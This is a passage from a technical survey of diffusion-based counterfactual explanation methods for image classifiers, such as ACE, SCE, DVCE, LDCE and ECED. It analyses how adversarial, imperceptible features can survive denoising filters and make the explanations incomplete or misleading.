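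These results mean that an imperceptible pattern can be a real predictive feature, and ordinary training does nothing to stop a network from using it. Ilyas and colleagues warn that explanation methods hide such features when they enforce assumptions about what an explanation should look like. They wrote this four years before ACE, but ACE's diffusion model, trained on photographs, enforces such an assumption.

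### Replies and later tests

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that come from faults in one classifier and reflect nothing in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist alongside perturbations that use non-robust features. They say Nakkiran's perturbations don't transfer to other networks, and that a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from the other kind. An explanation loses little if the filter removes only bugs, since ordinary photographs will seldom trigger them.

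Another objection is that the perturbations might contain small amounts of visible features. Gabriel Goh showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that a network can learn a little from such leakage when the target labels are random. This may be why even the adversarially trained network's perturbations gave 25.2%. Ilyas and colleagues answer that shifted labels control for leakage, because under those labels visible features point to the wrong class.

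*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) also examines how Ilyas and colleagues define a non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues concede that a mixture of a visible, useful feature and a faint, useless one would qualify, but they argue that a network trained on such mixtures would have failed on the unaltered photographs.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, found that a network can learn to classify correctly from a completely mislabelled training set of unaltered images. He regards the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. This weakens the experiment's evidence that the perturbations consist of natural features, since the new network may partly be copying the old one. But what it copied worked on unaltered photographs, so those photographs must contain patterns it can use.

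The finding seems to apply less well beyond supervised training, in which a network learns from labelled examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that non-robust features are of little use to networks trained in other ways, including diffusion models, and calls these features shortcuts specific to one kind of training. That is a reason to doubt that the features are "real" in a deeper sense, but they are still useful to the supervised classifiers that ACE explains. The problem may even be worse for ACE, because a diffusion model that makes little use of a faint pattern may not restore it when denoising a picture.

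### The classifier that the attack explains

ACE's attack optimises the output of $h = f \circ F_\tau$, the filter followed by the classifier $f$. The classifiers $f$ and $h$ may agree on nearly every ordinary photograph but respond to different small changes.

Security researchers have studied this combination in a family of defences based on *randomized smoothing*. The method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the class with the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how small a change can alter the vote. In the simplest case there are two classes, and the winning class gets a share $p$ of the votes. No change to the image with a Euclidean size below

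$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can then alter the result. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. The proof considers the worst possible classifier, whose decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the change $\delta$. Even then, the winning class keeps a share of at least

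$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < R$.

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) places a denoiser between the noise and the classifier so that randomized smoothing works with classifiers trained only on clean images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model as the denoiser. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows a random base classifier, so it also covers a majority vote over many passes through ACE's filter.

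The table shows the radius for ACE's settings if the winning class gets 99% of the votes. It uses the same approximate noise schedule as before, with pixel values from -1 to 1. The last column shows a change of size $R$ spread evenly over the whole picture.

| Images | $\sigma$ | $R$ at $p = 0.99$ | Brightness levels per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| CelebA | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
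| CelebA HQ | 0.72 | 1.67 | 0.48 |

The theorem thus rules out widespread changes only if they are smaller than about half a brightness level. A change of one or two levels everywhere would be invisible but could still flip the vote.

The theorem shows that the averaged classifier ignores some changes that may flip the bare one. For 71.1% of a sample of ImageNet photographs, Carlini and colleagues certified that the averaged classifier's vote was correct and that no change of size 0.5 or less could alter it (with pixel values from 0 to 1). They note that undefended classifiers often have an accuracy close to zero under attacks of this size. So for most photographs, a change this small can probably flip the bare classifier but not the averaged one. Salman and colleagues likewise write that their method protects the combined classifier, "not the old pretrained classifier".

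The guarantee doesn't apply to a single noisy pass, which is what ACE uses in each round. If 99% of passes return the original class, a change half as large as $R$ can't alter the vote, but it can raise the share of passes that return the other class from 1% to 12%. The theorem also doesn't cover the classifier on its own, whose prediction may flip under a far smaller change.

The denoiser's task is also easier in these defences than in ACE. Salman and colleagues stress that their denoisers need to remove only the Gaussian noise, not the adversarial perturbation. The noise and the vote provide the protection. ACE has no vote and relies on the filter to make adversarial changes ineffective.

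Carlini and colleagues denoise each image in one step because classifiers were less accurate on images that had gone through the whole chain of denoising steps. They suggest that repeated steps destroy information, "pushing part of the classification task onto the denoiser". *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also warns that errors accumulate over many steps and move the result away from the clean image. ACE uses a chain too, though a short one, so the attack may partly exploit how the denoiser fills in missing detail.

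Even a single denoising step removes something that classifiers use. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet classifier has an accuracy of 88.6% on clean photographs, but their defended version, which denoises each image first, reached 82.8%. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the loss came from imperceptible patterns and how much from fine visible detail.

### Why a valid image can be an incomplete explanation

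ACE's final images can still be valid explanations of the classifier without the filter, because a label change counts only if it also occurs without the filter. If ACE adds a frown and the label changes from "young" to "old", the whole edit was enough to change the unfiltered classifier's decision.

This check establishes that the change was sufficient, but not that it was the smallest change that would have worked. Let $A$ be the set of images that the bare classifier puts in the target class, and let $A_\tau$ be the part of $A$ that ACE can reach through its filter. Since $A_\tau$ lies inside $A$,

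$$\min_{x' \in A} d(x', x) \;\le\; \min_{x' \in A_\tau} d(x', x).$$

The original is therefore at most as far from the decision boundary as it is from ACE's image, and it may be much closer. Someone who sees the frown can conclude that the edit containing it is enough to change the classifier's decision, but not that the classifier needs a frown or relies mainly on frowns. The classifier may also use features that never appear in ACE's images.

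No single counterfactual is complete, and what it leaves out matters more to some users than to others. Someone who wants to know what visible change would alter a decision has no use for an invisible one. But a developer checking whether a medical classifier relies on the wrong thing needs to find the faint pattern, and an explanation that shows only a plausible visible feature could be worse for them than an obvious failure.

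### A classifier that relies on a faint scanner signature

Suppose a classifier detects a disease in scans. In its training data, most scans of sick patients came from scanner A, and most scans of healthy patients came from scanner B. Each scanner leaves its own faint pattern in the images, through its sensor or its file compression. Ilyas and colleagues mention theoretical models built on the same idea, in which a weak signal in every input encodes the correct label.

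The following calculation illustrates what ACE's filter would do and doesn't come from an experiment. Let the pattern have the value $+a$ for scanner A and $-a$ for scanner B along one direction in pixel space, with $a = 0.4$. In an image with 49,152 pixel values, this could mean shifting about 2,600 of them by one brightness level each. An ideal random denoiser that ignores the rest of the picture draws scanner A's pattern with probability

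$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2ay/\sigma^2}},$$

where $y$ is the pattern's value in the noisy image. Averaging over the noise shows how often the pattern survives.

| $\bar\alpha_\tau$ | Closest ACE setting | Passes that preserve the input's pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Street scenes | 98 |
| 0.90 | CelebA | 83 |
| 0.66 | CelebA HQ | 62 |
| 0.50 | Higher than any | 57 |

At the lowest noise level, the filter nearly always keeps the pattern, so the attack can flip the classifier by switching the pattern. Two of ACE's PGD steps could turn scanner A's pattern into scanner B's if every sign were right, although the search may take longer because the gradient is weak at first, as with the glasses. The resulting image would correctly explain the classifier but look the same as the original, and a viewer would probably dismiss it as adversarial noise. A distilled copy that had learned the same pattern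 would confirm the flip, and magnifying the difference between the two images might reveal the cause of the flip.

At the highest noise level, which scanner's pattern appears in the filtered image is almost random. Switching the pattern completely in the input raises the share of passes with scanner B's pattern only from 43% to 57%. The attack then has to change something else, and the developer does not learn about the scanners. If the classifier also uses visible signs of the disease, ACE may remove those, and the viewer will conclude that the classifier relies on the disease. If the classifier uses little besides the pattern, ACE will probably fail.

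A real denoiser would also use the rest of the picture, which can make the explanation more misleading. Suppose that 95% of the scans with visible disease come from scanner A, and 95% of the scans without it come from scanner B. Once the attack has removed the visible disease, an ideal denoiser at $\bar\alpha_\tau = 0.50$ produces scanner B's pattern in more than nine passes out of ten, although the input still has scanner A's. At 0.97 it does so in fewer than one in ten. The viewer would see the disease disappear, but the classifier would have flipped because of the faint pattern that changed with it. ACE's repainting stage limits this by copying the original pixels outside the mask, but the pattern can still change inside it.

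A trained denoiser may also fail to learn the pattern and drop it at every noise level. Developers could check this by training a small network to identify the scanner from unaltered scans, both before and after filtering. If it succeeds only before filtering, the filter is hiding the pattern. The shortcuts that Bender and colleagues planted in faces and grey squares don't test for this problem, because people can see them.

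### Small changes that are also meaningful

The small changes discussed so far have been invisible, but a change with a small Euclidean size can also alter what a picture shows. Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, generated such changes without using a classifier. They used a diffusion model that can draw a requested class, and added a term at every denoising step that pulled the result towards the original image. They produced 200,000 counterfactuals from 10,000 training images for each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers.

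The changes were no larger than those an adversarially trained classifier produced. Ordinary classifiers usually assigned the new images to the intended class, whereas adversarially trained ones often kept the original label. The adversarially trained classifiers were also less confident about training images that were close to a counterfactual. Distance to the counterfactual accounted for 39% of the variation in their confidence on CIFAR-10 and 24% on SVHN. Yeats and colleagues conclude that non-robust and semantic features overlap significantly, so a classifier trained to ignore small changes will also ignore some meaningful ones.

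The evidence is limited to small images, one classifier architecture and one type of attack. Yeats and colleagues report that their method sometimes failed on SVHN. They also measured counterfactual quality mainly by whether an ordinary classifier accepted the images, but such a classifier may respond to faint patterns that the diffusion model generated along with the visible ones. Human judgements of the same images would be a better test.

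If the conclusion holds, a stronger filter will also remove some visible features from ACE's explanations. The scanner calculation depends only on the distance between the two versions of the image and the amount of noise, not on whether anyone can see the difference. A short pen stroke with the same distance of 0.8 that turns one digit into another would survive the filter as often as the scanner's pattern.

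## Changes to the method that target leftover adversarial content

Researchers have tried several ways to remove the adversarial changes that survive denoising in ACE and related methods. Most replace or edit the classifier's gradient before it changes the image. This can remove misleading patterns, but the finished image then depends partly on something other than the classifier it is meant to explain.

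### Taking the gradient from a smoother model

SCE keeps ACE's denoising filter but takes its gradients from a different network. Bender and colleagues want to average the classifier's gradient over the neighbourhood of each image, so that an erratic response at one point counts for little. Computing this average directly would take too long. They instead distil the classifier $f$ into a second network, $\hat f$, which they design to vary smoothly. It has softer activation functions than the original, and its training includes attacked images and blends of two images. Each step of the search is then

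$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\,\nabla_z \hat f\big(F_\tau(z)\big),$$

where $z$ is the edited image, $\eta$ the step size and $\hat f$ the smooth network's score for the original class.

SCE repaints the image after every step, whereas ACE repaints only once, at the end. Bender and colleagues made this change to prevent a late repainting from spoiling an otherwise good image. When SCE produces a second explanation for the same photograph, it also blocks changes that the first one made. $\hat f$ determines the direction of the search, which ends when the original classifier $f$ changes its decision.

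The earlier two-direction example shows how averaging can suppress a rapid ripple in the classifier's logit. Suppose the logit contains the ripple $0.1\sin(\omega x_2)$ along the faint direction $x_2$, repeating every 0.02 units. The ripple changes the logit by at most 0.1, but its slope reaches 31, compared with 1 for the mouth. Averaging with Gaussian weights of standard deviation $s$ multiplies the ripple's slope by $e^{-s^2\omega^2/2}$. For $s = 0.01$, this factor is 0.007, which reduces the maximum slope from 31 to about 0.2, so the ripple has little effect on the attack.

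The term $50x_2$ in the same example has a slope of 50 everywhere, so averaging doesn't change its slope. Non-robust features can also have a constant effect, as in the toy dataset of Tsipras and colleagues. If SCE suppresses these features too, it is probably because $\hat f$ also trains on attacked images.

That training may also make SCE less faithful to the original classifier. A network trained on attacked images learns to ignore faint patterns, including those the original uses. If a classifier relies on the faint pattern a scanner leaves in its images, $\hat f$ may learn to rely more on visible signs of disease, and SCE's images would then not show the scanner's role. The final check with $f$ wouldn't reveal this.

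SCE also needs a diffusion model trained on the right kind of image. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, remove this requirement by using large image generators that others have already trained. Their method works on the generator's compressed version of the image and still takes its gradients from a smoothed copy of the classifier. At each step it estimates the clean compressed image $\hat z$ from the noisy one $z_t$ in a single pass:

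$$\hat z = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

As the equations are written, the method computes the gradient at $\hat z$ and applies it to $z_t$ without passing it back through the denoiser. Like DiME's shortcut, this saves memory and time, but the denoiser then can't weaken faint patterns in the gradient. The gradient does pass through the decoder, which turns the compressed image back into pixels, but that may offer little protection. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* reports that a gradient search in an autoencoder's compressed space, without a diffusion model, produced only imperceptible adversarial changes. SCE-LITE-HQ therefore depends more on its smoothed classifier than SCE does.

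Zeid and Bender report that their images match or surpass those of earlier methods in validity, fidelity, sparsity and diversity. They tested natural and medical images and produced explanations at resolutions up to 1024 by 1024 pixels.

### Adding a robust classifier

Augustin and colleagues combine two gradients in DVCE, their guided-diffusion method. Let $v$ be the gradient of the classifier under study and $w$ the gradient of an adversarially trained one. If the angle between them is larger than a chosen limit $\alpha$, DVCE steers the image in the direction

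$$u = \cos\alpha\,\frac{v}{\|v\|} + \sin\alpha\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|},$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ at right angles to $v$. If the angle is smaller, DVCE uses $w$ unchanged. The robust gradient is meant to replace invisible changes with visible features of the target class.

The two gradients usually point in quite different directions. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* measured the angle between them throughout the generation of 100 images and found that it exceeded 60 degrees in about 98% of cases. The paper also compared DVCE's images with images made from the robust classifier alone. The classifier under study changed the visible result only marginally, so the explanations largely showed the robust classifier's features.

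If the gradient of the classifier under study consists of faint patterns, people will mainly see the rest of $u$, even though that gradient supplies most of it. With a limit of 30 degrees, the gradient supplies $\cos^2 30° = 75\%$ of the squared length of $u$.

The two-direction example shows the risk when the very sensitive classifier, whose weight on the faint pattern is $w = 500$, is paired with a robust classifier that responds only to the mouth. Without the robust classifier, an attack through the filter changes the mouth by 0.038, which supplies 4% of the rise in the logit. If the attack follows $u$ instead, the mouth changes by 0.15 but supplies only 15% of the rise. The visible edit is now four times as large, and a viewer would reasonably take it for the cause, although the invisible pattern supplies the other 85%. DVCE steers the sampling process rather than attacking the input,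 so these figures only show how the problem could arise.

Augustin and colleagues report that DVCE's images are more realistic than those of two earlier methods, and that participants in a user study found more meaningful features in them. But DVCE's robust classifier is also trained to recognise the target class, so the features it contributes can lead other classifiers to predict that class, as in the later study of 300 ImageNet photographs, even if they don't explain the classifier under study. DVCE also needs a robust classifier trained on similar data, which may not exist for private medical images.

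### Keeping gradients that agree with the diffusion model

LDCE, the method proposed in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, does without a second classifier. It uses a diffusion model that can generate images of a requested class. Such a model predicts noise both with the class label, $\epsilon_c$, and without it, $\epsilon_{uc}$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla_x \log p(c\mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x\mid c) - \nabla_x \log p(x),$$

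so the difference $\epsilon_c - \epsilon_{uc}$ indicates which changes make the image more typical of class $c$, according to the diffusion model.

LDCE compares this difference with the classifier's gradient $g$ at each position $i$ of the compressed image:

$$g_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} g_i & \text{if } \angle\big(g_i,\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_{uc})_i\big) \le \gamma,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

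The threshold $\gamma$ is between 45 and 55 degrees, depending on the dataset. The rule should remove adversarial patterns because the diffusion model is not expected to associate them with the target class.

On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the rule lowered the flip rate from 98.4% to 83.1%. It also improved FID from 21.7 to 14.0 and sFID from 27.1 to 19.3. The lost flips may have been adversarial, but they may also have relied on genuine features that the diffusion model didn't associate with the class. A version based on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, had an FID of 21.0, hardly better than without the rule. This is perhaps because Stable Diffusion was not trained on ImageNet.

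The rule is less strict than it sounds, because it compares very short vectors. Stable Diffusion's compressed image has four numbers at each position. Two random directions in four dimensions lie within an angle $\gamma$ of each other with probability

$$\frac{2\gamma - \sin 2\gamma}{2\pi},$$

with $\gamma$ in radians. That is 9% at 45 degrees, 12% at 50 and 16% at 55. Even a gradient unrelated to the diffusion model's would therefore pass the test at roughly one position in eight. LDCE then rescales what remains to a fixed length, so the filtering doesn't weaken the overall push.

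The part of the gradient that the rule keeps also points in roughly the same direction as the diffusion model's own class gradient. Even a network with random weights could produce recognisable features of the target class, because the rule keeps the parts of its gradient that happen to agree with the diffusion model's. The random-network test used on DVCE would show how often this happens.

The rule can also hide shortcuts. If a smile classifier relies on a copyright tag, a diffusion model prompted with "a photo of a smiling person" probably won't associate the tag with smiling. LDCE would then delete most of the gradient that leads to the tag. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* acknowledges the related problem that social biases in the diffusion model can produce misleading explanations.

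The best evidence for LDCE comes from a test on photographs. LDCE's images suggested that a ResNet-50 misclassifies young bald eagles because they lack the adults' white heads, and that it mistakes painted wooden spoons for maracas and closed-toe sandals for running shoes. The researchers collected 50 photographs of each kind from the internet and found error rates of 88%, 74% and 48%. They then retrained the network's last layer on half of the photographs, and error rates on the other half fell by 40%, 32% and 16%.

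This test is larger than ACE's, which used a few photographs of frowns and cheekbones. It shows that the explanations can help find real weaknesses, but not how many of LDCE's individual flips were genuine. On the three animal pairs used to test ACE, LDCE's class-based version flipped 88% to 100% of the images, slightly more than ACE with $\ell_2$. But its images resembled the originals less, with similarity scores of 0.62 to 0.78 versus 0.78 to 0.90.

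Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2025), in *DocVCE*, use the same rule to explain classifiers of scanned documents, which sort pages into types such as letters and memos. Their first experiments with plain classifier guidance had produced adversarial examples. They adopt a threshold of 45 degrees and add a second stage that restores unnecessary changes:

1. Divide the counterfactual image into four patches.
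2. Put the original content back into one patch at a time.
3. Keep the restoration if the image stays in the target class and the classifier's confidence stays within a set margin of 0.1.
4. If the class changes, divide that patch into smaller ones and repeat, down to 16 by 16 pixels.

For a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 business documents, this stage reduced the total pixel change by 73% without losing any flips. Average confidence fell from 97.6% to 89.6%. In one example, the first stage had changed a letter's title, header and signature to make it a memo, but the second stage showed that changing the header was enough.

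This stage uses only the classifier under study, so the result doesn't depend on what another model has learned about the class. But it can't distinguish a visible edit from a faint pattern. If a faint pattern in one patch is enough to keep the new label, the procedure may undo a visible edit elsewhere and leave an adversarial example. That would be useful to someone testing ACE, because it would show that the visible edit wasn't needed. Saifullah and colleagues warn that the stage may work poorly on natural images, which lack a document's clear separation of text and background.

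### Restricting what the attack may change

*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* proposes ECED, which limits the attack to one region of the image. It first uses Score-CAM, an existing technique, to make a heatmap of the pixels that support the original class. During the attack, it sets the gradient to zero wherever the heatmap is below 0.5. This is meant to prevent the many tiny, invisible changes across the background that can flip the class. With fewer positions available, the attack needs more steps, which the paper argues build up a larger change in the object itself.

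The paper proves that the pruned gradient stays within 90 degrees of the full one. The reason is simple. If $v$ is the gradient $u$ with some entries set to zero, then $u\cdot v = \|v\|^2$, so

$$\cos\angle(u,v) = \frac{\|v\|}{\|u\|}.$$

This is positive as long as anything remains, so a small enough step still lowers the classifier's loss. The proof doesn't show that the change is meaningful, and the mask lets through a faint pattern on the animal's fur as easily as a change to its stripes.

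On the three animal pairs, ECED flipped a ResNet-50's prediction for at least 98.5% of the images. Its COUT scores were between 0.68 and 0.82, while ACE's best scores were between −0.25 and 0.34. Raising the heatmap threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 improved COUT from 0.79 to 0.84 but lowered the flip rate from 100% to 95%. The comparison on faces is weaker because ECED explained a VGG-16 and ACE explained a DenseNet121.

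As a further check, the researchers made new heatmaps of some finished images, and these highlighted the changed features. But the heatmaps came from the same classifier, which would also respond to an adversarial pattern in those places.

ECED is faithful to the classifier in that every gradient comes from it, but it also gives Stable Diffusion a text description of the target class during denoising. Some stripes may appear because of this text rather than because the classifier responds to stripes. Running ECED with a neutral description would help separate the two influences. The heatmap also covers only regions that support the original class, so ECED could miss a change elsewhere, such as the coloured spots ACE added to buildings.

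Qiao and colleagues restrict features instead of regions. They take the classifier's internal representation of an image and train a second network to split it into a causal part $C$ and a spurious part $S$. The training rewards $C$ for influencing the label and requires both parts together to rebuild the representation. A small classifier $g$ then learns to predict the label from $S$ alone. The attack adds a penalty $L_S$ when an edit changes $g$'s prediction:

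$$x' \leftarrow P_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x' - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x'}\big[L_{class}(F_\tau(x');y') + \lambda_S L_S\big]\Big).$$

A mask and repainting follow, much as in ACE.

The split relies on $C$ and $S$ being independent. A watermark that strongly predicts the class could end up in $C$, since the training rewards influence on the label. If it ends up in $S$, the attack avoids it, and the explanation does not show a shortcut that the classifier may use. Qiao and colleagues accept that the classifier may use such features but consider changes to them uninformative.

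Their method flipped the classifier's decision on 97.9% of the CelebA-HQ faces for smiling and 96.2% for age, far more than ACE in the same tests. The causal penalty is unlikely to be the reason, because increasing it lowered the flip rate. More likely, flips are easier because the main attack leaves out ACE's distance term, though this may also let more faint changes remain.

The animal images are another reason for caution. Qiao and colleagues call their results visually indistinguishable from ACE's, yet for horses and zebras their method flipped the classifier's prediction on 93.3% of images and ACE on 76.7%. If the images do look the same, the extra flips may come from changes that people can't see, though the gap could be only five images if each test used 30. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, rated Qiao and colleagues' images higher than ACE's on seven of eight datasets, but ratings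 of the visible edit are unlikely to reveal a hidden pattern.

### Fresh noise and fixed noise

ACE adds fresh noise in every round, whereas LDCE adds noise once and then denoises without further randomness. Saifullah and colleagues compared LDCE with a version that draws new noise at each denoising step. On two of their three document collections, the random version produced more realistic images for all three classifiers. For a ResNet-50 on the smallest collection, it lowered FID from 39.8 to 20.2. But on RVL-CDIP, it raised FID from 7.7 to 9.0.

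They suggest that randomness corrects the image's course each time the classifier's gradient disturbs it. This agrees with the Gaussian calculation, in which a random chain removes more of a faint pattern than a deterministic chain does. But FID measures realism, so the comparison doesn't show whether fewer flips were adversarial.

FiRe, a method from August 2026, refines images under fixed noise. In a loop like ACE's, fixing the noise would make the gradient steadier between rounds, and any change in the result would come from the edit rather than from new noise. But in the linear two-direction example, fixing the noise wouldn't change the gains, so the invisible pattern's share of the logit change would stay the same.

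The disadvantage is that the attack could adapt to that one draw. In the linear example, if the attack stopped as soon as the class flipped, a new draw would undo the flip about half the time. Filtering the finished image again with many new draws and counting how often the flip remains would reveal this problem with little extra computation.

### Editing without an attack

DiDAE replaces the attack with editing an image's internal representation and decoding the result into a new picture. It therefore does not search through pixel patterns that could exploit the classifier's peculiarities.

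Even so, more than a third of DiDAE's flips on Camelyon17 didn't carry over to the distilled copy. An attack can't have caused these failures, so a low NA doesn't always indicate adversarial optimisation. Some of these edits may be close to the decision boundary, and NA undercounts such edits, or decoding may have changed fine detail that only the original classifier responded to. Similar causes may explain part of ACE's lower NA on the same task.

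DiDAE can explain a classifier only through the edits its representation allows. If the representation doesn't capture a faint scanner signature, DiDAE can't show that the classifier uses it. A gradient does contain information about every pattern the classifier responds to, although the filter may then remove some of it.

### How the repairs compare

The table compares the methods by which model their images mainly explain and which checks were made outside that model. Qiao and colleagues' method is listed as CECAS.

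| Method | What it adds or changes | What the image explains | Test on another classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | Gradients from a smoothed copy, repainting at every step | The smoothed copy, with flips confirmed by the original | Yes, a distilled copy |
| SCE-LITE-HQ | A smoothed copy with a pretrained generator | Mainly the smoothed copy | Scores for fidelity, sparsity and diversity |
| DVCE | A robust classifier's gradient | A mixture of the two classifiers | Yes, several classifiers in a later study |
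| LDCE | A test of agreement with the diffusion model | The original classifier where the diffusion model agrees | No, but tests on real photographs |
| DocVCE | LDCE's rule, fresh noise and restoration of patches | The same as LDCE | No |
| ECED | A heatmap mask and a text description of the target | The original classifier within the mask, mixed with the effect of the text | No, only heatmaps from the same classifier |
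| CECAS | A penalty on features judged spurious | The original classifier without the penalised features | No, but ratings by GPT-4o |
| DiDAE | Edits to a representation, with no attack | The original classifier's response to the available edits | Yes, a distilled copy |
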